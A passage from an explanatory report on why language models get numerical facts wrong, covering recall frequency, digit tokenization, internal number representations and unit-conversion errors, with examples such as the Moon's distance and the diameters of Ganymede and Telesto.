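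Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between article-like and conversational wordings of questions and found no significant effect. Wording seems to matter more when the prompt contains a competing claim. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted what the models had learned, and found that the phrasing of the question, or even unrelated prose, could substantially change how much a model relied on its memory. A model may therefore answer differently when a user mentions having read that Ganymede is 4,000 km wide than when the user just asks how wide it is.

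### How frequency and model size combine

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted a formula for recall. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, and scored whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For 16 openly available models with 1 to 405 billion parameters (another word for weights), the best fit was:

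quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

P is the number of parameters, which must be in billions for the constants to make sense. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in a public database, used as a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training text. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, so quality is close to zero for small models on rare topics, rises as models get larger or topics get more common, and then levels off.

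Putting numbers into the formula gives these predicted scores:

| Model size | Climate change (about 1,200,000 works) | Rural school dropout (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

According to the formula, making a topic ten times as common helps about as much as doubling the size of the model. Scale alone is therefore an inefficient way to fix errors on rare facts. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on rural school dropout would require a model with about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the largest they tested.

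The formula explains 60 percent of the variation in the scores. Models of the same size but different training differed by up to 0.23, which neither P nor S explains. Smith also co-founded the service that graded the references, though the co-authors checked it against human reviewers and found that it never passed a fabricated reference as real.

A bigger limitation is that Smith and colleagues tested only references. They say that numerical quantities remain untested, so their constants shouldn't be applied to counts of moons. One of their examples is close to our subject, though. Eight of the nine political science references from a 1-billion-parameter model were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. The model had learned the title and the form of a reference, and filled in the year.

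*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models on factual questions, many of which ask what year a museum, university or sports club was founded. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91 percent of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li argues that better training methods can improve reasoning, but a model can't work out a founding year by reasoning. Even if it can narrow the date to roughly the last 500 years, the exact year still takes about 9 bits to store.

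By the same arithmetic, a moon's diameter to the nearest kilometre, between 1 and 10,000 km, takes about 13 bits. Li cites estimates that models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, the diameters of all 285 known moons of Saturn would need one or two thousand parameters, not counting the names, and large models have many billions. But that capacity is shared with everything else in the training text, and training has more chances to adjust the weights for a fact that appears more often.

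Frequency also matters in studies where researchers know what text a model was trained on. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, even early in training. *LMEnt* (2025) found that larger models learned facts better than smaller ones when the subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but that size made little difference for rarer facts. This seems to contradict Smith and colleagues, whose larger models recalled more obscure papers. But the largest LMEnt model had about a billion parameters and may have been too small to show the effect.

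### Similar figures on the same page

A page about Jupiter's moons typically gives a radius, a distance from Jupiter and an orbital period for each of Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto. To answer a question about Ganymede's diameter, a model has to produce the figure for the right moon and the right quantity. Callisto's diameter, about 4,821 km, appears in nearly the same wording, so it can disturb the recall of Ganymede's. Researchers call this interference.

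Smith and colleagues based the shape of their formula on an account of this kind. A model has to represent far more facts than it has independent directions for them, so the representations overlap. Recalling one fact also picks up a little of many others, which acts as noise. In a model with N dimensions available for facts, two random representations overlap by about 1/√N, so a bigger model has less noise. A fact that appears often in the training text has a stronger signal, and recall succeeds when the signal is stronger than the noise.

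Smith and colleagues point out that the good fit doesn't prove this account, because other mechanisms could give the same curve. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) provides some more direct evidence. It measured the overlap between a model's representation of a topic in English and its representation of another language, and found that topics with more overlap generally had lower recall in that language. This is a correlation, and it concerns languages rather than moons, but it supports the same account.

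### Sources that disagree

Sometimes the training text contains two different figures for the same quantity. Even Wikipedia has contradictions. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from the English edition and confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3 percent, contradicted something elsewhere in it. The true share is probably higher, since their software may have missed some.

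They also collected 331 contradictions and sorted them by type. Numerical contradictions made up 54.7 percent, and in 42 percent of those the two figures differed by one unit, often in a date. Another 10.6 percent of the contradictions came from different definitions of the same term, as with Jupiter's mean and equatorial radii.

A model that reads both versions doesn't necessarily settle on one. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports what happened when researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on altered versions of facts it could already answer. They then asked about each fact in ten different ways:

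- For 37.2 percent of the facts, the model gave the correct answer to some prompts and the altered one to others.
- For 29.1 percent, it gave only the altered answer.
- For 21.4 percent, it gave neither.
- For 12.2 percent, it gave only the correct answer.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked inside four small models for where conflicts between contradictory training texts appear. They invented 2,000 people and wrote a short biography of each. They then added a second biography for half of them that changed one fact, such as the university. They trained one copy of each model on all the biographies and another copy without the contradictions.

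A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers can extract a provisional prediction of the next word after each one. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies' predictions became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the predictions of the copy without contradictions continued to become more certain, while the other copy's became less certain as the rival answer gained probability. Pham and colleagues suggest that the model may store the two versions separately, so that they compete only at the end.

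If that holds for numbers, a model that has read both 5,262 and 5,268 km for Ganymede would tend to give one or the other, rather than an average. It can then make further errors when writing out the digits. The experiments exaggerate the problem for famous figures, though. Pham and colleagues gave the models one biography for each version, whereas the correct distance to the Moon appears on the web far more often than any mistyped one. They also had much less success changing a model's answer by altering its inner workings when the facts were about real people and events.

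### Our Moon and Telesto

Telesto, a small moon of Saturn, is about 25 km across. It shares its orbit with the much larger Tethys and with another small moon, Calypso, which is about 20 km across. Suppose someone asks a model without search how wide our Moon is and then how wide Telesto is.

The Moon's diameter, 3,475 km, appears in thousands of texts and in many forms, including plain sentences, quiz questions and comparisons with the width of Australia. Both the repetition and the variety help a model learn it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated sentence with training on varied examples of the same fact, and found that models could apply the fact more flexibly after the varied examples. A large model has almost certainly encoded the Moon's diameter and will nearly always recall it. If it gets the figure wrong, it will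 most likely give another well-known number about the Moon, such as the radius, 1,737 km, or the diameter in miles, 2,159.

Telesto's diameter appears mostly in tables and in short, similar articles. In the tables, the next row is usually Calypso, which is similar in size and orbits Saturn at the same distance. If the model answers "20 km", it may have guessed, failed to retrieve the right figure, or given Calypso's diameter.

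A tester can narrow this down with the WikiProfile method by giving the model an article about Telesto that stops just before the diameter. If the model continues with 25 km, the figure is probably in the weights, and the model has a good chance of recalling it if it thinks before answering. If it still writes 20 km, the tester can ask for Calypso's diameter. An answer of 25 km would suggest that the model has stored both figures and swapped them. If none of this produces the right number, the model probably never stored it, and the practical remedy is to look it up.

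## How does a model produce the digits of a number?

A model that has learned the Moon's distance from Earth still has to write the number one token at a time, and a wrong token near the start causes a much larger error than one near the end.

### Splitting the number

Models differ in how they split a number into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models and OpenAI's open GPT models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits, while Qwen models use one token per digit. A Llama 3 model therefore produces "384,400" as three tokens, including the comma, and a Qwen model produces it as seven.

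Claude probably also splits numbers into groups of three digits. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports the counts from Anthropic's token counter, which gives estimates, as a number was lengthened one digit at a time. The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits and so on, as it would if Claude grouped digits in threes from the left.

When digits are grouped in threes from the left, a comma changes how the number is split. Ganymede's diameter splits into "526" and "2" when written as 5262, but into "5", the comma and "262" when written as 5,262. With the comma, the model therefore produces only one digit in its first step instead of three.

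The grouping also affects which errors are easy to make. To write "5,622" instead of "5,262", a Llama 3 model needs to choose only one wrong token, "622", while a Qwen model has to get two digits wrong in a row. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that Olmo3, an open model, mostly writes the digits after a decimal point in groups of three. Inventing the "417" in "5,262.417 km" would therefore usually take it a single choice.

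### Choosing each token

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = e^(z/T) / (sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)

T is a setting called the temperature. When it is close to zero, the software almost always takes the token with the highest score. When it is 1, the software draws a token at random according to the model's own probabilities. The software then adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next token.

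Suppose that after "The Moon's average distance is" a model assigns a probability of 0.96 to "384", then 0.999 to the comma, then 0.99 to "400". The probability of "384,400" is the product of the three, about 0.95. Some of the other 5 percent can still lead to a correct answer, because the distance in miles starts with "238".

If the software draws "348" instead of "384", the model can't delete it. The model continues from "348" and produces a number that looks as normal as the right one. A model that reasons before answering may correct the error before it gives its answer, but when a model answers directly, the reader gets the first number it produces.

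### What a wrong digit costs

Changing a digit by an amount Δ changes the figure by Δ times that digit's place value, so:

relative error = Δ × place value / reference value

The first digit of the Moon's distance in kilometres stands for hundreds of thousands and the last for ones, so an error of one in the first digit is 100,000 times as large as an error of one in the last.

| What goes wrong | Figure written | Relative error |
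|---|---|---|
| First digit, 3 becomes 4 | 484,400 km | +26% |
| Second digit, 8 becomes 9 | 394,400 km | +2.6% |
| Third digit, 4 becomes 5 | 385,400 km | +0.26% |
| Last digit, 0 becomes 1 | 384,401 km | +0.00026% |
| First token, "384" becomes "348" | 348,400 km | −9.4% |
| Last token, "400" becomes "999" | 384,999 km | +0.16% |

When a model with three-digit tokens gives the Moon's average distance in kilometers (384,400), an error in the last token has little effect. Any three digits after "384," put the answer within 0.2 percent of the correct value, provided the model then stops. An extra group of three zeros would make the distance a thousand times too large.

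Haas and colleagues grade answers about large quantities with a 5 percent margin. A margin that wide accepts most errors that start at the third digit or later, so a test that uses it mostly checks whether the model got the first two digits right.

The size of the error from a wrong first digit also depends on the digit. Jupiter's equatorial diameter is 142,976 km, and changing the 1 to a 2 makes the figure 70 percent too large. If a number begins with 9, changing that digit by one alters the number by at most about 11 percent.

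### The first token is also the least certain

Models tend to be least certain at the start of an answer, where a wrong digit causes the largest error. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open models general trivia questions in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. In the model they examined step by step, Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty was highest at the first token of the answer and dropped sharply after it. The uncertainty at that token predicted whether the answer would be right almost as well as the average uncertainty over the whole answer.

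They then asked the questions again, but wrote the first token of the correct answer for the model and let it continue. This fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. Larger models made fewer errors, but supplying the first token fixed a similar share of errors in all but the three weakest models.

A hint can also give the answer away. A person told that the city that hosted the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing. Sok and colleagues tested this by giving four models the correct start of an answer and a wrong start that was about as probable and began the same type of answer. The models continued the correct start with more certainty 60 to 67 percent of the time, versus 50 percent by chance. So the hint seems to bring out some stored knowledge as well as adding information. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models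 often fail to recall facts they have stored.

The experiment would need more care with numbers, because models split them differently. Giving a Llama 3 model "384" reveals the Moon's distance to within about 0.2 percent, so the model would have little left to recall. If a Qwen model is given "3", the distance could still be anything from 300,000 to 399,999 km. A fair test would have to compare models that split numbers in the same way, or count only the digits that the hint left out.

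### Does the model have a sense of size?

A model may encode roughly how large a number should be before writing it. In each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a probe, to estimate a quantity from these activations.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used models' activations to predict their answers to questions about numerical facts. They asked Llama 2 and other open models for the birth years of people and for the populations, elevations and coordinates of places. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a few directions in the space of its 5,120 activations predicted most of the variation in the model's answers, but the prediction was much weaker for elevations.

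They also found that shifting the activations along these directions changed the model's answers. The unedited model correctly said that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. As they pushed further along one "birth year" direction, it answered 1929, 1957, 1968 and eventually 2012.

The changes were sometimes abrupt. The model gave the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000. One step up the "population" direction changed the answer to 10 million, and further steps gave 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the last two numbers are common in the training text as the populations of China and the world. If so, a model whose internal estimate of size is distorted may write a familiar number of roughly that size, which would make the error harder to spot.

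Different properties also share some of these directions. Editing the birth year often shifted the death year too, although some of this is reasonable because people live for a limited time. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar overlap in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers also put unrelated questions and their numerical answers before the real question. The models' answers shifted towards the average of those numbers, and the shift was larger with more examples and in smaller models. A list of large distances earlier in a conversation could therefore raise a model's answer for a distance it remembers poorly.

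### Codes for single digits

A model can't produce all six digits of 384,400 from a rough sense of size alone. Levy and Geva (2024) found in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models also represent each digit of a number separately. They began with the errors that Llama 3 8B made when adding several numbers. If the correct sum was 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of its wrong sums had only one wrong digit, which often wasn't the last.

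This is odd for a model that has a single token for each number up to 999. Levy and Geva looked for an explanation in the activations, using a probe that places each digit d on a circle, like the hours on a clock:

position = (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

On this circle, 9 is next to 0. Probes of this kind recovered every digit of a number with 91 percent accuracy in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. A probe for reading the whole number at once succeeded less than 1 percent of the time.

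The digit codes affect the output, but they aren't the whole mechanism. Levy and Geva edited one digit's code to move it halfway round the circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases, and roughly half of the results came close. A random number would have matched 0.1 percent of the time.

Larger models have similar codes. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) read a number's last digit (its remainder after division by 10) almost perfectly from models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

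It is less clear how large an error these codes tend to produce. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that when the small model Qwen3.5-2B got a multiplication wrong, it missed by only 1.1 percent on average, although a model that stores digits separately could be as likely to get the first digit wrong as the last. When its tens digit was wrong, it still matched the correct digit in being odd or even 93 percent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. The model seems to have kept the rough size of the number and whether the digit was odd or even, but lost the digit itself. Models from two other families didn't show the odd-even pattern, so it may not be general.

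### Knowing the size and saying it

A model can also hold numerical information that doesn't reach its answer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) studied this in open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Mistral 7B, a probe recovered the size of numbers in the input with a median error of about 2.3 percent on synthetic text and 19 percent on scientific papers. The first figure makes the probe look more accurate than it generally is, because Yuchi and colleagues fitted it to very specific prompts.

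For the Moon's distance, an error of 2.3 percent would be almost 9,000 km, and an error of 19 percent would be about 73,000 km. An estimate with either error is accurate enough to rule out the distance to Mars, but not to choose between "384" and "382".

They then asked the models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The open models answered correctly only 50 to 70 percent of the time, although a probe could read the right answer from their activations with over 90 percent accuracy. Two of the models almost always picked the second number, apparently copying the pattern of the example in the prompt, so their scores are a poor measure of how well they compare numbers. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, got 94 percent right.

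Something similar happens when a model recalls the numbers instead of reading them in the prompt. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters for figures such as river lengths, and separately asked which of two rivers was longer. Comparing the models' own figures would have given the right answer more often than asking them directly did. The order in which the question named the rivers strongly affected the choice. So a model may give the right diameters for Ganymede and Titan and still say that Titan is wider.

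Most other experiments on digits use arithmetic, counting or comparison, so we can only infer that recalled figures depend on the same mechanisms. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gives some support for this inference. In six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the same set of directions carried the answer whether the model was counting items or copying a number from the prompt. Recalled numbers might use these directions too, but the experiment didn't test them.

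### A preference for small digits

In many collections of real numbers, such as populations and prices, more figures begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the probability that the first digit is d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1 percent of numbers start with 1, 17.6 percent with 2 and 4.6 percent with 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found that the digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text closely follow this pattern. They wanted to know whether models learn the pattern and make errors because of it.

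Shao and colleagues gave six open models arithmetic and algebra problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The models wrote too many small digits, especially 1. For each wrong answer from Mistral 7B, the researchers also recorded the first incorrect digit. Small digits were even more common among these, in proportions close to Benford's law.

They traced the preference for the digit 1 mainly to neurons in the model's last layers, units that raise the scores of particular tokens. In four models, they switched off the 0.01 percent of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, and only while the model was writing digits. The models then wrote fewer 1s on all four kinds of problem tested, and between 0.2 and 5 percent of the answers went from wrong to right.

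But other answers went from right to wrong. On one set of problems, 5.0 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers went from wrong to right while its accuracy fell by 0.8 points, so about 5.8 percent must have gone from right to wrong. Across the 16 combinations of model and problem type, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.4 to +1.3 points. The neurons clearly affect which digits a model writes, but the preference for 1 seems to explain few of the errors, unless a more precise edit would improve accuracy more.

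For recalled facts, the preference may be useful. If a model has no information about a river's length, and river lengths follow Benford's law, then 1 is the best guess for the first digit. The test by Shao and colleagues penalises this guess because its digits are all equally common. The preference does harm when the model has weakly learned the right figure but outputs a common number instead.

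Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, describe how this could happen. In models with up to 405 billion parameters, they found that a prediction combines how common a token is in general with how well it fits the text so far:

p(token) ∝ (general frequency)^λ × (fit with the context)

The exponent λ is high when the text offers few clues and lower when it offers more. Suppose a model is writing the diameter of Telesto, which is about 25 km. Its memory of the fact makes "25" three times as likely as "10", but "10" is ten times as common in the training text. If λ is 0, this frequency has no effect and "25" remains three times as likely. If λ is 0.5, the frequency favours "10" by a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2, which makes "10" slightly more likely than "25". For the Moon's distance, the memory is so strong that the general frequency of "384" should hardly matter.

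Liu and colleagues measured this for all kinds of tokens and only speculate that models have a separate fallback for numerals. A tester could look for such a fallback by collecting wrong diameters that models give for small moons. If the wrong diameters begin with 1 much more often than the true ones do, the preference for small digits affects recalled facts as well.

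## How do unit conversions go wrong?

If a model gives the Moon's distance from Earth as 384,400 miles instead of 384,400 km, all six digits are correct, but the distance is 61 percent too large.

### Three ways to reach a figure in miles

When someone asks for the Moon's distance in miles, a model can get to a number in three ways:

- It can recall the figure in miles. NASA Space Place and many other pages give 238,855 miles, so the model may not need to convert anything.
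- It can recall the figure in kilometres and convert it: 384,400 / 1.609344 ≈ 238,855.
- It can recall the figure in kilometres and copy it next to the word "miles".

A model that recalls the Moon's distance in miles can still pick the wrong figure, such as 252,088 miles, the distance when the Moon is farthest away. Converting from kilometers can fail at more steps, because the model has to recall 384,400, recall the number of kilometers in a mile, divide by it, and get the arithmetic right. If it multiplies instead, it puts the Moon about 618,600 miles away, which is 2.6 times too far. It can also skip the conversion and label the kilometer figure as miles, which puts the Moon 384,400 miles away.

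The digits of a converted figure often show how the model reached it. For the Moon's average distance of 384,400 km, dividing by 1.6 gives 240,250 miles, and multiplying by 0.62 gives 238,328. An answer of 238,855 comes either from memory or from a conversion with a more precise factor, and a reader can't tell which.

People make conversion errors too. Space.com's page for children, *How Far Is the Moon?*, gives the distance as "384,400 kilometers or 230,600 miles". The mile figure is 3.5 percent too low. Multiplying 384,400 by 0.6 gives 230,640, so the writer may have used a rough factor, though it could also be a typo. A model that learned this figure and repeated it would pass a test that allows errors of up to 5 percent.

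A large model can probably recall the Moon's distance from Earth in miles. For the width of an obscure moon like Telesto, about 15.5 miles, it is more likely to convert the figure in kilometres or copy it unconverted.

Copying is consistent with how some small models handle units. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tested seven open models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models did well when the two lengths were far apart and much worse when they were close. In the close cases, where the lengths differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the true difference explained only 2 percent of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preference. Two crude cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76 percent. The model seems to have used the number and the unit as separate cues instead of converting both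 lengths to the same unit. This is only indirect evidence about recalled facts, because the task was comparison and the models answered without reasoning first.

### What the size of an error suggests

The ratio of the stated value to the true one often points to the cause of the error. The examples are illustrative, except for the figure of 230,600 miles, which comes from Space.com.

| Stated / true | Likely cause | Example |
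|---|---|---|
| 1.609 | Kilometre figure with the word "miles" | "The Moon is 384,400 miles away" |
| 0.621 | Mile figure with the word "km" | "The Moon is 238,855 km away" |
| 0.621 | Kilometres converted to miles twice | "The Moon is 148,400 miles away" |
| 2.59 | Multiplying by 1.609 instead of dividing | "The Moon is 618,600 miles away" |
| 0.87 | Nautical miles given as ordinary miles | "The Moon is 207,600 miles away" |
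| 2 | Diameter given as the radius | "Ganymede's radius is 5,262 km" |
| 0.5 | Radius given as the diameter | "Ganymede is 2,631 km across" |
| 0.805 | Radius in kilometres given as the diameter in miles | "Ganymede is 2,631 miles across" |
| 10, 100, 1,000 or their inverses | Wrong metric prefix, misplaced decimal point, or "million" for "billion" | "The Moon is 384,400 metres away" |
| 0.95 to 1.05 | Rounding or a rough conversion factor | "The Moon is 230,600 miles away" |

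Repeated digits are better evidence of a unit slip than a ratio of about 1.6, the number of kilometres in a mile. "384,400 miles" for the distance to the Moon repeats the kilometre figure exactly, so it is almost certainly a unit slip. If a model gives Telesto's diameter as 40 km instead of 25, the ratio is also 1.6, but the answer may be a guess.

Two mistakes can also combine into an error that looks like poor memory. A model that gives Ganymede's diameter as "2,631 miles" has correctly recalled the moon's radius in kilometers but mislabeled both the attribute and the unit. The diameter is 3,270 miles, so the answer is 20 percent too low, and a reader would probably assume the model had misremembered the number.

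A mismatch between figures in two units isn't always an error. A graphic in NASA's *Five Things to Know about the Moon* gives the Moon's distance as 250,000 miles or 400,000 km, because NASA rounded each number separately. An exact conversion of 250,000 miles is 402,336 km, but that would add digits to a figure that NASA meant as a rough one.

### Asking for the same fact in another unit

If models stored facts independently of units, they would answer equally well in any unit they could convert to. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, tested this with three kinds of facts:

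- GDP per person in 2021 for 148 countries, in 112 currencies.
- Food prices, in ten units of weight. There were 2,413 prices from countries that sell food by the kilogram and 369 from the United States, which uses the pound.
- Distances between cities, in ten units of length. There were 3,120 pairs of cities in Germany, Russia, China and Japan, and 780 in the United States.

They tested seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Aya Expanse families. The prompts told the models to write only a number, which left no room to write out a conversion. The score measures how close the answers were:

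score = 100 × (1 − average of min(|stated − true| / true, 1))

A perfect set of answers scores 100. The cap keeps a single absurd answer from ruining the average, but it also gives zero to every answer at least twice the true value. The score for a unit mix-up also depends on its direction, so "384,400 miles" would score 39 and "238,855 km" would score 62.

Bui and colleagues first let the models choose the unit. The models gave 80 percent of the GDP figures in US dollars. They always priced food by the pound for the United States and by the kilogram elsewhere. They always used kilometres for distances outside the United States, and used miles for 73 percent of the American pairs. People normally use these units for such facts, so they are probably the most common in the training text.

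The models then answered in every unit. Seven models and five datasets (food prices and distances each count as two) made 35 combinations. The default unit scored best in 28 of them, and its lead over the next-best unit was statistically significant in 22 of those 28.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on food prices per kilogram and only 29 on the same prices per pound. A pound is 0.454 kg, so converting between the two prices takes one multiplication. Scores for the other units suggest that the model often skipped this step. The last column shows what a model would score if it always gave the correct price per kilogram without converting it.

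| Unit | Weight in kg | Llama 3.3 70B's score | Score for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilogram | 1 | 57 | 100 |
| Peittha (Myanmar) | 1.63 | 46 | 61 |
| Sèr (Pakistan) | 0.93 | 41 | 93 |
| Pound | 0.454 | 29 | 0 |
| Geun (Korea) | 0.6 | 27 | 33 |
| Catty (Malaysia) | 0.605 | 24 | 35 |
| Jin (China) | 0.5 | 17 | 0 |
| Troy pound | 0.373 | 6 | 0 |

Llama scores higher on the peittha than on the pound, but it probably doesn't know the peittha better. Copying a price without converting it lowers the score less for the peittha and the sèr than for any other unit in the table, and these two have the highest scores after the kilogram. Llama's score for the pound is higher than copying alone would explain, so the model probably converted some of those prices. This is an inference from the scores, because Bui and colleagues don't report how often the models copied.

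A model may know the factor of 2.2 between pounds and kilograms and still not apply it. Llama can handle the two units in other cases. On American food, it scored 73 for prices per pound and 75 for prices per kilogram. Copying the per-pound prices would have scored at most 45 per kilogram, even if Llama had known every per-pound price perfectly.

The loss was small for city distances, which are closer to our subject. Llama 3.3 70B's score for cities outside the United States fell from 75 in kilometres to 71 in miles. Copying the kilometre figures would have scored 39 even if they were all exactly right, so Llama must have recalled or converted most of the mile figures. This may be because kilometres and miles often appear side by side in text. Llama scored 0.3 when asked for the same distances in ken, a Japanese unit of about 1.8 metres.

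The currency results are less relevant to the Moon, because a model also has to recall an exchange rate for the right year. The average score was 63 in dollars, 53 in euros and 1 in Sudanese pounds. The language of the question didn't explain the gap. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked in Korean for an answer in won, it still scored 38 points lower than in dollars.

### Writing out the conversion

Bui and colleagues then gave the models room to work. In one version they asked for the figure in the default unit, then for the conversion factor, and then for the result. In the other they told the model to explain briefly before answering. This is how the models with at least 70 billion parameters did on average in non-default units, compared with their score in the default unit:

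| Facts | Number only | Separate questions | Explaining first | Extra cost of explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | −72% | 0% | +1% | +302% |
| Food prices, kilogram countries | −59% | −5% | −8% | +206% |
| Food prices, United States | −29% | −5% | −9% | +187% |
| City distances, kilometre countries | −58% | −8% | −4% | +210% |
| City distances, United States | −73% | −7% | −8% | +185% |

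The losses in the "number only" column are so large partly because they cover units like the ken. Working step by step removed most of the loss but cost three to four times as much because the answers were longer. Smaller models gained less from it, and their loss on GDP fell only from 77 to 44 percent.

When the models explained their currency answers, they started from dollars 91 percent of the time. This suggests that explaining helps because the model can write the familiar figure first and then convert the number already in its text, instead of recalling and converting in a single step.

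Working step by step can also help with pure conversion, where the model has no facts to recall. *NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on problems ranging from "856 grams = ? milligrams" to sums of days and hours. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 48 percent of the English problems right when it answered directly and 77 percent when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". Llama 2 70B got 44 percent either way.

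Most of the errors concerned the scale between units, such as missing that a decimetre is ten centimetres. When Xu and colleagues added conversion factors to a prompt that already contained worked examples, ChatGPT's score fell from 80 to 76 percent in English and rose by only one point in Chinese. ChatGPT's main difficulty was apparently using the factors.

These scores are out of date because models that think before answering are now common, whereas the 2024 prompts had to ask for that thinking. But a short reference answer written without thinking is still close to the "number only" condition.

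### Errors of exactly ten, a hundred or a thousand

Metric conversions should be easy because they only move the decimal point. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, tested this on 3,600 generated word problems. For 1,000 of them, a second version gave the quantities in a smaller unit but still asked for the answer in the original one. For example, a board might be 330 centimetres long instead of 3.3 metres, but the question would still ask for the total in metres. Other versions used scientific notation, fractions, percentages or number words.

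The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the five open systems, two of which are the same Qwen model compressed to different degrees. The "original wording" column covers all 3,600 problems, and each of the other columns covers 1,000.

| System | Original wording | Smaller units | Scientific notation, first marking | Scientific notation, corrected marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3 | 99.8 | 34.7 | 98.5 |
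| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5 | 99.7 | 14.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5 | 99.9 | 22.6 | 88.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6 | 97.1 | 1.7 | 98.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9 | 69.9 | 0.5 | 99.6 |

Four of the five systems had little or no trouble with the smaller units. Mistral Small 4 answered 69.9 percent of the problems correctly, down from 98.0 percent on the same problems in their original units. Of its 301 errors, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by a factor of 100 and 99 by a factor of 1,000.

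In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres each. Mistral correctly calculated the total as 3,630 centimetres, then gave the final answer as "3630 meters" instead of 36.3 metres. This is the same error as "384,400 miles", though here the model had written the correct unit one line earlier.

Atta-Duncan cautions that we can't tell from the answers what happened inside the model. The errors also depended heavily on the kind of problem. Mistral got 98 percent right when it had to add two volumes and 44 percent when it had to multiply a length. Its median answer was 11 tokens long, compared with 168 to 205 for the Qwen models. These short answers may have contributed to its errors, since writing out the conversion helps, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

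The collapse in scores on scientific notation was mostly due to a marking error. The parser, the program that read the answers, accepted "1.494e4" but not "1.494 x 10^4", and the prompt hadn't specified which form to use. Once Atta-Duncan corrected for this, Mistral's score rose from 0.5 to 99.6 percent. Many of the Qwen models' remaining failures were answers that hit the length limit. The correction didn't fix Mistral's unit errors, because the parser had read "3630 meters" correctly and the answer itself was wrong.

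Neural-network graders can have a similar problem. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) found that a fact-checking model handled changes of wording well but failed to recognise the same quantity in a different unit or notation. A grader with this flaw could reject "238,855 miles" when the reference answer is 384,400 km.

### Errors that pass from one step to the next

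Thinking helps models convert units, but it also creates intermediate figures that they can misread. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first few steps of solutions to 100 school maths problems and asked them to finish the solutions. They then restated a value in those steps in a different unit.

In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days, and the task is to find his total time in hours. The original solution converts 240 minutes to hours by dividing by 60. The altered version gives the same total as 14,400 seconds, so a model that still divides by 60 gets 240 hours instead of 4.

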